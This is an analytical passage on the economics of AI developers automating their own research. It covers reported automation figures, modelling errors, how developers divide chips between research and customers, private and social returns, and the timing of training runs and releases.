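Developers can observe their own research directly, and some have begun to publish figures. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over a working year. List prices may be well above OpenAI's own costs, but models that leave out AI use are clearly becoming less accurate descriptions of how OpenAI works.

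OpenAI does not claim that research has sped up by as much. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. Agents needed human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

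Tadepalli explains that Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index by dividing its model research into 378 task categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

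The two findings are consistent, because an index can rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months without the pace of progress doubling. Suppose that AI did 26 per cent of the tasks instantly and at no cost in the task model of the last section, with σ at 0.5. Moving the researchers to the other 74 per cent would raise research effort at most 1.8-fold, and progress would speed up by less than that if λ is below one. At 50 per cent, the same calculation gives a fourfold increase in research effort, so further increases in the index could matter much more.

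### Errors in using these figures

A modeller can easily count AI labour twice. Suppose that staff and experimental computing tripled every year, and that AI tools raised research effort by a further 30 per cent a year. Effort then grew 3.9-fold a year, so if efficiency tripled each year, the return to research effort was 0.81. A modeller who leaves out the tools gets a return of 1, which already includes some of AI's contribution. Multiplying that return by the effect of capability on research effort counts the contribution again.

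Tadepalli limits this error by measuring the return over years in which AI did little of the research, so staff numbers can approximate total research effort. The periods still don't match, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Adding OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days to a reported gain in researchers' productivity would also count the same labour twice, because the agents' work produces much of that gain.

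The amount of code written is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as research output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A modeller who mistook this for an eightfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 index points would get 13 per cent per point, close to the threshold. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote more of the code. Much of the extra code may also have little value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

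A return measured when people did the research may not hold when AI does it. METR compared AI agents with people by asking the agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but people could keep finding them for longer. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-defined problem. If they are typical, a return of 1, estimated from the years of human research, is too high for a laboratory that mainly adds more AI labour.

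### What developers could publish

Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. So outsiders depend on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Most of the missing numbers are ordinary business records, and developers could publish many of them as yearly totals or shares without revealing their methods.

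| What developers could publish | What a modeller could estimate from it |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve |
| Savings from new methods in training runs of several sizes | Whether better algorithms are worth as much as more compute |
| Shares of research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, with the growth of each | Growth of research effort |
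| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of human research labour |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much research AI does by itself |

The effect of capability on research productivity is the hardest number to estimate, and measuring it requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A developer could assign a new model to some research teams and an older one to others, with the same computing budget for every team. The models should be several index points apart, because the effect of a single point would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between teams. With a gap of eight points, teams using the newer model should achieve about twice as much if each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, and 3.4 times as much if each raises it by 15 per cent.

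The developer should count improvements that still work in a large training run, rather than code written or tasks finished. It should repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since the effect of a point is probably rising. For the models that follow, each trial should last long enough to show whether the teams with the better model keep their lead or just find the easy improvements sooner.

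## Solving for how much a developer invests

Once a modeller has a law of motion and rough values for its parameters, they add a decision-maker. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can divide them between running AI services for customers, which earns money now, and research, which makes every chip more productive later.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu split this problem into two parts. The developer first decides how much computing power to use for training and for serving customers, and how much research to do. It then chooses the cheapest combination of chips and people to do that much research. Whitfill and Wu estimated only the second part, but a developer changes the growth rate mainly through the first.

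### Selling AI services or doing research

Suppose that efficiency, A, grows at rate g while a developer uses all its chips for research, and stays constant while it uses them all to serve customers. Revenue is proportional to A, because a chip delivers twice as much service when AI runs twice as efficiently. The developer discounts future revenue at rate d and plans up to a fixed date. Suppose also, for now, that prices stay the same and ideas don't get harder to find.

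Moving the chips from customers to research for a day costs a day's revenue. It also raises A, and with it the revenue from every later day of selling. With s years left, an extra dollar a year until the end is worth (1 − e^(−d × s))/d dollars today. Research therefore pays as long as:

g × (1 − e^(−d × s))/d > 1

Near the end, too little time remains to earn back the lost revenue, so the developer switches to selling. Setting the two sides equal gives the length of the final selling period:

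s = −ln(1 − d/g)/d

If g is 1.1, which triples efficiency every year, and d is 0.1, the developer sells only in the last 0.95 years of its plan. If the plan lasts three years, it does research for the first 2.05, which makes its chips 9.5 times as productive. After discounting, it earns 2.7 times as much as if it had sold from the start.

The final selling period is just as long in a ten-year plan, so the developer would do research for nine years before serving any customers. Without an end date, it would put off selling forever, because another year of research always adds more than discounting takes away. The modeller therefore has to justify the end date, which might be when efficiency reaches a ceiling or when investors lose patience. If d is at least as high as g, the developer never does research.

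When ideas get harder to find, g falls as A rises. The formula still works if the modeller uses the value of g at the time of the switch. If g has fallen to 0.5 by then, the developer sells for the last 2.2 years.

Real developers sell and do research at the same time. The model gives an all-or-nothing answer because it assumes the developer can double its sales without cutting its price. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It assumes, more realistically, that the monthly value of the lab's services rises with the square root of their quantity, so doubling the quantity raises the value by only 41 per cent.

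If revenue follows the same square-root rule, the first few chips that serve customers earn far more than the rest, so the developer always uses some chips for customers. In the three-year example, it starts with 8 per cent of its chips serving customers and raises this to about 22 per cent after a year. It still uses all its chips for customers in the last 0.95 years. Gan assumes a split instead of solving for one. In the numerical scenario, a lab at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for customers, whatever the returns.

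### Falling prices and the need for cash

Competition usually lowers the price of a given AI service over time. For the developer, a falling price works like a higher discount rate, because later sales earn less. The next table starts from the simple version, where revenue is proportional to sales, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Final selling period | Research in a three-year plan |
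|---|---|---|
| Constant prices, d = 0.1 | 0.95 years | 2.05 years |
| Constant prices, d = 0.4 | 1.13 years | 1.87 years |
| Prices fall by half every year, d = 0.1 | 1.61 years | 1.39 years |
| Prices fall by two-thirds every year, d = 0.1 | the whole plan | none |

Even a fourfold rise in the discount rate has little effect on how much a developer invests in research, because efficiency grows much faster than future revenue is discounted. Prices matter more. If prices fall as fast as research can raise efficiency, research only keeps revenue per chip constant, so the developer does better by selling now.

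A developer also has bills to pay during the years when it earns nothing. Suppose its chips cost $10 billion a year to rent and would bring in $20 billion a year if they all served customers at today's efficiency. If nobody will lend to the developer or invest in it, it has to use half of its chips to serve customers so it can pay the rent.

As efficiency rises, the developer can earn the same $10 billion with fewer chips. Efficiency doubles in the first year instead of tripling, and serving customers then takes only a quarter of the chips. After two years, efficiency has risen fivefold instead of ninefold, and serving customers takes a tenth of the chips. A lack of cash therefore slows the developer most at the start, when investors' money is worth most to it.

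Serving customers can also help research, because their feedback is useful training data. If the developer's efficiency still grew at a rate of 0.3 while it was only selling, the final selling period would lengthen from 0.95 to about 1.1 years.

### Obsolescence caused by rivals

An AI model loses value when a rival releases a better one, even though it doesn't wear out. Zhang and Zhang (2026) build a theory of the AI industry around this loss in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their theory, a few large developers sell access to their models, and customers care how good each model is compared with the others. Each developer's progress therefore lowers the value of its rivals' existing models, and even the market leader has to keep investing to hold its position. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect.

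A developer can have less reason to do research when its results lose value quickly, but customers who leave a developer that falls behind also come to one that gets ahead. The sell-or-research problem can include both effects. Suppose that rivals' efficiency grows at a rate of 0.5 whatever the developer does, and that revenue per chip depends on the developer's efficiency relative to theirs.

If a 1 per cent lead raises revenue per chip by 1 per cent, a developer that stops its research loses 39 per cent of its revenue within a year. It stops research and only sells for the last 16 months of its plan. If the same lead raises revenue per chip by 3 per cent, the developer loses 78 per cent within a year of stopping, and it continues research until the last five months. Its results become obsolete faster, but each one brings in so many more customers that longer research is worthwhile.

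If all developers research longer for this reason, none of them gets ahead. Customers get better models, but each developer earns much less revenue than it expected. A later section covers how rivals respond to one another.

Zhang and Zhang's model includes only part of the reflexivity that a large developer faces. A developer's research raises its own productivity and lowers the value of its rivals' models, but no developer can change the growth rate of the technological frontier, the best efficiency that current designs and hardware allow, which is constant. Zhang and Zhang's simulations confirm their derived results but add no new mechanisms, so they show that the theory is consistent but provide little evidence about how strong the effect is in the actual market.

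### How developers divide their chips

Published figures suggest that developers put most of their computing power into research. According to Epoch AI, which relied on media reports, OpenAI used more computing power in 2024 for experiments than for serving customers and final training runs combined.

Epoch AI also collected figures for Anthropic, based on reporting by The Information near the end of 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and development, including training, and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research and development took about 60 per cent of the total.

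The $2.7 billion of computing supported revenue of $4.5 billion, or $1.67 per dollar. At the same rate, the computing Anthropic used for research would have earned another $6.8 billion. This is an upper limit on the revenue it gave up, since it would probably have had to lower its prices to find that many customers. Anthropic's total expenses were about $9.7 billion, so revenue covered less than half of them.

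The 60 per cent alone isn't enough to infer Anthropic's planning horizon. In the square-root version of the model, a developer uses 40 per cent of its chips to serve customers about a year and a half before the end of its plan. But a developer with a much longer plan would choose the same split if it needed the cash, or if it feared losing customers to rivals while it did research.

Developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training runs that produce the models customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find this pattern in documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Before a final run, developers test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. A modeller who counts only final runs as research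 will greatly underestimate what developers invest.

Internal coding is a newer use of chips. OpenAI reported that coding's share of its research computing rose a hundredfold within six months, so that share was at most 1 per cent at the start. The chips could have served customers instead, so the cost of internal coding includes the lost revenue. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which amounts to at least $150,000 in lost sales per working year if customers would have paid those prices.

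Developers can acquire more chips or rent out the ones they have. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A developer that can rent out chips should add chips to its own research only while the last one added is worth more to it than the rent. But when the renter is a rival, it can also use the chips for research that may make the owner's models obsolete.

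### A small firm, a large developer and a planner

So far, all growth in efficiency came from the developer's own research, apart from its rivals' progress. Suppose instead that every developer uses the same pool of methods, and that research by the whole industry raises efficiency at a rate of 1.1. If one developer switches its chips from research to serving customers, it loses only its own contribution to that growth. The next table shows the results if the others continue their research and prices stay constant.

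| Developer's share of the industry's research | Final selling period | Research in a three-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.8 years | none |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 30% | 1.65 years | 1.35 years |
| 100% | 0.95 years | 2.05 years |

The small firm in the first row, which can take progress as given, sells for the whole period and relies on others to improve its methods. It would do research only if it could keep the results to itself. The developer with 30 per cent gives up revenue for more than a year because its own research noticeably raises what it can earn later.

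A planner who controls every developer's chips would make the choice in the last row. Users typically gain more from AI services than they pay for them, and the planner counts that extra gain, while a single owner of all the chips would not. If users always gain the same multiple of what they pay, such as three times, counting the extra gain doesn't change the date of the switch, because it raises the value of services today and services later in the same proportion. It does change how many chips the planner would buy.

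A large developer also has to consider how today's progress affects its later research. If efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent gain puts the developer about three days ahead. With a fixed number of chips, it stays three days ahead. That lead amounts to 2 per cent if progress later becomes twice as fast, but only half a per cent if progress slows to half its speed.

A small firm that takes the growth rate as given would expect the gain to stay at 1 per cent. A large developer that understands its influence on that rate will therefore invest more than the small firm if progress is accelerating, and less if progress is slowing.

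Many studies of AI investment use the small firm's view even for very large companies. In Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the productivity of the AI sector occasionally jumps by chance, and companies' spending does not make a jump more likely. Companies invest more after a jump and when they think another is likely. If capital receives a third of the sector's income, a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold jump makes companies want 78 per cent more capital before any jump happens.

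Wachter and Wachter apply the model to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital investments totaled $381 billion in 2025 and were forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. Companies this large may well believe that their spending helps bring about the next jump. If so, they have a reason to invest that the model leaves out, and the 2.7-fold rise in productivity that Wachter and Wachter infer from the companies' spending may be too high.

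### Why private and social returns differ

Economists usually compare a firm's return on research with a planner's by listing the effects the firm ignores. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model includes three of the main ones. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), by Charles Jones and John Williams, adds another, the duplication of research.

Developers invest too little because users keep part of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that users gain substantially more from chatbots than developers earn.

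Developers also invest too little because some of the benefits of their research spill over to later researchers, including those at rival firms. How much developers lose this way depends on how easily rivals can copy their work. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers between AI developers could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A follower that knew exactly how a new model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying others' results were enough.

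Duplicated work has the opposite effect and leads to too much research. If λ is 0.5, a small firm that does 1 per cent of all research makes about 1 per cent of all discoveries, but its rivals would have made half of these anyway. A developer that does 30 per cent of the research takes some of the duplication into account, because some of it is between its own teams. For each discovery its extra research seems to bring, it counts a gain of 0.85 of a discovery, while the planner counts 0.5. AI developers may duplicate a lot of work, since they keep many of their methods secret.

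Business stealing also leads to too much research, because revenue that a developer takes from a rival is not a gain to society. Zhang and Zhang's Red Queen effect makes the gap between private and social gains large, since customers switch readily when one model overtakes another.

The next table puts the gaps together for a project that costs $100. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect of the project | A small firm counts | A large developer counts | A planner counts |
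|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Faster research by the developer later | 0 | $30 | $30 |
| Benefits that users keep | 0 | 0 | $60 |
| Help to other developers' research | 0 | 0 | $40 |
| Discoveries that others would have made anyway | 0 | −$5 | −$25 |
| Revenue taken from rivals | 0 | 0 | −$50 |
| Total | $90 | $115 | $145 |

The small firm rejects the project, while the large developer and the planner accept it. If the project took $100 from rivals instead of $50, the planner's total would fall to $95. The planner would then reject a project that the large developer accepts, so the developer would be investing too much.

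The evidence suggests that the economy as a whole does too little research. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams estimated that the best level of American research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. In their 2000 model, which included all four gaps, firms still usually did too little research, except when heavy duplication was combined with high interest rates.

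AI could be such an exception. A few developers pursue similar ideas in secret, and investors in a risky industry expect high returns. But if AI does much of the research, each discovery also speeds up the next, which makes spillovers more valuable. Nobody has measured all four gaps for AI, so economists can't yet tell whether developers do too much research or too little.

Accidents create another gap, because a developer whose AI system causes damage may lose customers and pay compensation, but other people bear the rest of the harm. In the example, $50 of expected harm to others would lower the planner's total from $145 to $95, which is also enough to reject the project. A severe enough risk could outweigh all the other gaps combined.

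The gaps affect the kind of research as well as the amount. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models growth when AI is used in research and firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are from each other. Firms ignore what their discoveries contribute to future ones, and under certain conditions society would be better off if they chose a somewhat different distance. A subsidy for all AI research would therefore not necessarily correct what developers work on.

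### GATE and other planner models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is one of the most complete attempts to solve for investment in AI. A planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides computing power between training larger models and running existing ones. Spending on research determines how fast hardware and software improve, subject to duplicated effort and diminishing returns. AI then takes over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

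The planner can't buy unlimited chips at once. The cost of expansion rises steeply with its speed, because factories and data centres take time to build. In *GATE*, the planner can also be unsure how much human work AI will ever be able to do. The planner starts with several possible paths, which look the same at first, and rules some out as AI improves. This uncertainty can reduce or delay investment.

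*GATE* uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition between AI companies. It warns that this may substantially overstate growth, because the planner counts every benefit of research while companies capture only a fraction. *GATE* therefore includes an optional "R&D wedge", ξ (xi). When the wedge is on, the planner evaluates research spending as if only 1/ξ of it had an effect. The default for ξ is 8, and users can choose any value from 2 to 20.

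If the speed of progress depends on spending to the power λ, a wedge of 8 divides the perceived return by 8^λ, which cuts it to an eighth only if λ is 1. *GATE*'s documentation gives a central estimate of 0.14 for λ in software research. It multiplies the λ of about 0.4 for Stockfish by 0.35 because higher spending doesn't raise the amount of research labour one for one.

With λ at 0.14, a wedge of 8 lowers the perceived return by only 25 per cent. If the value of better software stays the same, the planner then spends about 29 per cent less on software research. With λ at 0.4, the same wedge would lower the perceived return by 56 per cent. To represent a given gap between private and social returns, a modeller should therefore choose ξ and λ together.

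The published formula for the perceived return also omits a division by ξ. As written, it implies that a larger wedge makes research look more attractive whenever λ is below one, so anyone rebuilding the model should restore the division.

The wedge can only represent too little research, because its values start at 2. To represent an industry where business stealing and duplication dominate, a modeller would need a wedge below one. The planner also makes its plan with the wedge in place and never revises it, even when research turns out to be more productive than it expected, whereas a real developer would notice and invest more.

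*GATE* thus solves for investment and growth together, but it assumes a decision-maker that doesn't exist. Its solution is useful as a standard of comparison. As a forecast of investment, it will be too high if spillovers and users' benefits are the largest gaps between that decision-maker's incentives and a real developer's, and it could be too low if developers overinvest to take customers from one another. *GATE* has no rival firms, so it can't show which is the case.

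Planner models can also show how investment should change over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a well-known model of the climate and the economy. In the combined model, the best share of output to invest in AI falls at first, because early investment brings large research gains that shrink as ideas get harder to find. The share rises later, once AI has taken over more of the economy's tasks and investment in it becomes more valuable.

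### The decision to automate research

Other recent models choose some of the quantities that matter to a developer and take the rest as given.

| Model | What somebody chooses | What the model takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | A planner chooses investment in chips and research | The order in which AI takes over tasks |
| Tadepalli | A developer divides its people and chips among research tasks | The amount of computing for AI researchers, and which tasks AI can do at each level of technology |
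| Gan | A regulator chooses rules for using computing power | How the lab divides its computing power without them |
| Zhang and Zhang | Developers choose prices and research | The growth of the technological frontier |
| Wachter and Wachter | Companies choose how much capital to hold | The size and probability of jumps in productivity |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Nobody chooses anything | A fixed rule that turns output into investment |

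None of these models has a profit-seeking developer that decides how much of its research to automate while knowing that the decision will change the pace of progress. Tadepalli's model comes close, because its developer divides researchers and chips among tasks as a profit-seeking company would. But the developer doesn't decide how much to set aside for research, and Tadepalli leaves the division of computing power among its uses to future work. Cunningham and colleagues ask which research tasks developers will choose to automate as AI improves, and how those choices will affect the strength of the feedback.

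The developer's size matters for this decision. For example, suppose people do a research task for $10 million a year, and AI could do it for $12 million, including the revenue the chips would otherwise earn. A firm that considers only the cost of the task will leave it to people. But automating the task might also speed up research enough to reduce the computing the firm needs to serve its customers.

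If a large developer spends $5 billion a year on that computing, cutting the bill by 0.04 per cent covers the extra $2 million. A start-up that spends $5 million would need to cut its bill by 40 per cent. The large developer may therefore automate research well before AI is cheaper than people, which then helps make AI cheaper for everyone else.

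## Choosing when to train or release a model

A developer that has decided how much to invest must still choose when to start its next large training run. If it waits, it will have better chips, better methods and perhaps more money, but less time to train before the model is due.

### The rule for a given growth rate

Suppose the model is due at date T, and the developer starts training at date S with the chips and methods it has on that day. The amount of useful training it can do per month grows at a rate g, which is the sum of the growth rates of hardware, software and spending. The best starting date follows in three lines:

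training done by the deadline = e^(g × S) × (T − S)

change from starting slightly later = e^(g × S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

the change is zero when T − S = 1/g

The run should therefore last 1/g. With ten months left before the deadline, for example, waiting another month shortens the run by a tenth, so the developer should wait only if a month's progress more than makes up for the lost training time. If less than 1/g remains, the developer should start at once.

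*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to AI. If better hardware is the only reason to wait, the best length for a run is 3.6 years. Better software reduces this to 1.2 years, and rising budgets reduce it to 6.5 months. The paper treats these figures as upper limits, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better equipment.

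The same threshold appears in an older problem, where researchers want to finish a calculation of fixed size as soon as possible. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Waiting, or "slacking", then finishes the calculation sooner only if it would take more than 26 months on today's computers, which is 1/g. If it would take 41 months, researchers who do nothing for a year and then buy a new computer finish about three months earlier than if they had started immediately.

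Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies the rule to recent trends. Each year, hardware improves 1.37-fold for a given price, software improves threefold, and spending on training grows 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these multiples (0.315, 1.099 and 1.253) add up to 2.67, so the best run lasts 1/2.67 = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. Rahman also considers a treaty that slows the three growth rates to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which would lengthen the best run to about two years.

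Economists of AI disagree about whether to include spending growth when calculating the maximum useful length of a training run. Epoch AI leaves it out because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so they don't need to wait for a larger budget before starting. If software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the maximum is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Leading developers' training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027 if that trend continues.

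But the best length for a training run is independent of spending only if software doesn't improve. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case where the developer buys chips during the run but has to keep the methods it started with. Rising budgets then shorten the best run from 1.2 years to 10.2 months, because a developer that starts later can use better methods on all the chips it buys afterwards. With Rahman's growth rates, the same formula gives about 6.3 months.

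The rule also assumes that the developer owns its chips. A developer that can rent as many chips as it wants should wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of them. Sevilla and colleagues leave this case aside because they are interested in the largest runs, which would need too much of the available capacity.

The rule has weak support as a description of what developers do, so it is better suited to working out what they should do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the rule with past training runs and finds that their lengths fit all the upper limits except the shortest, but that the data don't support the underlying account of how developers choose. In a reply to that post, a defender of the rule says that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by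 releasing later. The defender still expects a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays fast.

### When the developer produces part of the growth

A large developer has to ask whether growth will continue at a rate of 2.67 while it waits. The next table recalculates the best run under different assumptions about growth. The last column shows how much training a developer with a distant deadline would lose by ignoring the change in growth and training for 4.5 months anyway.

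| What happens during the wait | g | Best run | Training lost by keeping to 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 2.67 | 4.5 months | none |
| Software progress slows by 16% | 2.49 | 4.8 months | less than 1% |
| Half of software progress stops | 2.12 | 5.7 months | 2% |
| All software progress stops | 1.57 | 7.7 months | 11% |
| Software progress and spending growth both stop | 0.31 | 38 months | 71% |

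The 16 per cent in the second row is the slowdown calculated earlier for a developer that supplies 30 per cent of all research effort and stops its research entirely. This slowdown lengthens the best run by only about ten days. With λ at 0.5, software progress would halve only if a developer with three-quarters of the industry's research effort stopped its research. Even then, the old rule works almost as well as the new one, because training for slightly too long or too short a time makes little difference.

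The correction becomes large only if most of g depends on the developer. This could happen if the developer keeps its methods secret and uses few of anyone else's, so that its own research is its only source of better software. Its budget may also depend on its releases, if customers and investors pay for more chips only when they see a better model. Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. A developer that waits for this trend to make a larger run possible is therefore waiting partly for its own decision to spend more.

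A developer can still run most of its experiments while it waits to train a model, since Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a minority of research computing. It may even run more of them. If the final run would have taken 10 per cent of the developer's research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, postponing it leaves 11 per cent more for experiments. Suppose that 1 per cent more computing for experiments speeds up software progress by 0.4 per cent. Software then improves about 4 per cent faster during the wait, and the best length for a training run falls slightly, to 4.4 months.

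A modeller therefore has to specify what the developer's chips and researchers do during the wait. If the chips run experiments, waiting speeds up progress. If they serve customers, software may improve more slowly while the budget grows faster. If the developer furloughs its researchers to save money, some of the progress it is waiting for won't happen. The usual equation treats these three plans as a single option, "wait", although they lead to different growth rates.

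### When everyone waits for everyone else

*Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) describes the same problem for starships. A ship that leaves today may arrive after a faster one launched later. As long as travellers expect growth to continue regardless of when they leave, they have a reason to wait, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap.

Kennedy's example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second, according to Centauri Dreams. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's conclusion that the crew should wait about 635 years and then travel for 145. If the achievable speed doubles every hundred years, the waiting rule gives almost the same travel time, 1/g = 144 years. Once the 635 years have passed, ships that leave later also arrive later, so there is no reason to wait longer.

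Waiting stops being worthwhile much sooner if growth is faster. Heller (2017) calculates in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* that the top speed of vehicles has doubled every 15 years since 1804. At that rate, waiting leads to an earlier arrival only for journeys that would take more than about 22 years with the technology available at the time.

Kennedy's travellers expect growth to continue no matter who waits. A reader who commented on the article at Centauri Dreams considered what happens when it doesn't. In 1982 the reader had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. Waiting would have worked for this reader because other people made the hardware. But if everyone waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for their development would collapse and they would not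 arrive.

AI developers could fall into this collective version of the trap. Suppose each wants to train a model that would take a year with today's methods and budget. At a growth rate of 2.67, each plans to wait 4.4 months and then train for 4.5, finishing after 8.9 months instead of twelve. If they all stop research and investment during the wait, only the hardware improves. Training then takes 10.7 months, and they finish after 15.1, three months later than if nobody had waited. If chip companies also stopped improving their products for lack of sales, nobody would gain anything by waiting.

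Developers have less reason to wait once they notice that progress has slowed, which limits the trap. For simplicity, we ignore spending and assume that software progress falls in proportion to the share of developers who stop research. A developer with a year left before a deadline then gains from waiting only if g is above one. Hardware contributes 0.315 to g, so software has to improve at 62 per cent of its usual rate or more. Once more than 38 per cent of developers have stopped research, the others do better by training now.

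Developers who continue their research while they wait lose only the progress that depends on large training runs or on revenue from new models. That loss could still matter for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. If every developer waits for someone else to test such a method in a large run, no one will find out whether it works.

### When growth slows or accelerates

So far g has stayed constant before the developer starts training. If g changes, the developer should use its value on the starting date, so the best run length depends on the deadline. The next table covers software alone, which takes eight months to double for the first time in every column. In the slowing case, a fixed number of people do the research and β is 0.8. In the accelerating case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, β is again 0.8, and λ is 1.

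| Time until the deadline | Slowing progress | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15.5 months | 11.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 36 months | 20.8 months | 11.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 48 months | 26.1 months | 11.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 60 months | 31.5 months | 11.5 months | 0.5 months |

Diminishing returns make runs longer, because starting later brings less and less improvement. A developer that planned an 11.5-month run four years ahead would start more than a year too late.

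With accelerating progress, runs become shorter and approach zero length. Because these equations reach infinity after about 62 months, a developer with a later deadline should not start training before then. No real developer can train a large model in two weeks, so the last figures in that column are not practical advice.

The rule can also become unstable well before then. Suppose the model is due in twelve months. Progress now has a growth rate of 0.8 per year, a doubling about every ten months, but in six months AI will take over most research and the rate will jump to 4, a doubling about every two months. Since 1/g is now 15 months, a developer following the rule starts at once and gets twelve months of training at today's standard. If it instead waits nine months and trains for three, its chips and methods will be about four times as good, and it will get the equivalent of 12.2 months.

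The two plans are almost equally good, but a small change in the date of the jump makes one clearly better. If the jump comes a month earlier, starting in month nine gives the equivalent of 15.9 months. If it comes a month later, starting in month nine gives only 9.3, and the developer should start today. The best starting date therefore moves by nine months because of a change in the forecast that nobody could justify from the data. A modeller should compare the total for every starting date instead of stopping at the first one that satisfies the rule.

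Waiting may also prevent the jump. AI can take over research in month six only if someone has trained a model good enough to do it. If the developer is waiting to train that model, progress stays slow throughout the wait, and starting today is clearly better.

### What a developer gains by finishing earlier

The rule treats the deadline as fixed, but a developer usually chooses its own release date. If it delays both the start of training and the release by three months, and still trains for 4.5 months, the model gets almost twice as much effective training at a growth rate of 2.67 per year. If one unit of growth adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the estimates above, the model will score about 4.3 points higher.

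Delaying the release leaves customers without the model for three months. Suppose the earlier version would score ten points more than its predecessor, and a successor will replace whichever version is released nine months after the earlier release date. Customers would get a ten-point improvement for nine months with the earlier release, or 14.3 points for six months with the later one. If revenue is proportional to points multiplied by months, the earlier release earns about 5 per cent more (90 against 86), even before counting anything the developer learns from it.

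Releasing a model earlier also affects later growth through revenue. If revenue covers 40 per cent of the budget and stops growing during a delay, while investors' contribution still grows 3.5-fold a year, the budget at first grows at a continuous rate of about 0.75 a year instead of 1.25. The best length for a training run then rises from 4.5 to 5.5 months, and each month of delay improves the model less than the developer expected.

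Developers also learn from customers' use of the model, which provides training data and reveals failures that internal tests missed. The reader who ran the year-long calculation in 1982 made a similar point, that without writing and testing the code then, there would have been nothing to learn from. A developer that waits for the best possible model loses this experience and the revenue from an earlier release.

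The gain from using the model in research depends on how strong the feedback is. If each index point raises research effort by 3 per cent and λ is 0.5, a ten-point improvement speeds up software progress by about 16 per cent. A three-month delay then leaves the developer's software about 4 per cent less efficient than it would have been. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, progress accelerates when each point raises research effort by 15 per cent. At that level, the same delay leaves the software about a quarter less efficient. The loss carries over to every later model, although it shrinks over time if progress is slowing.

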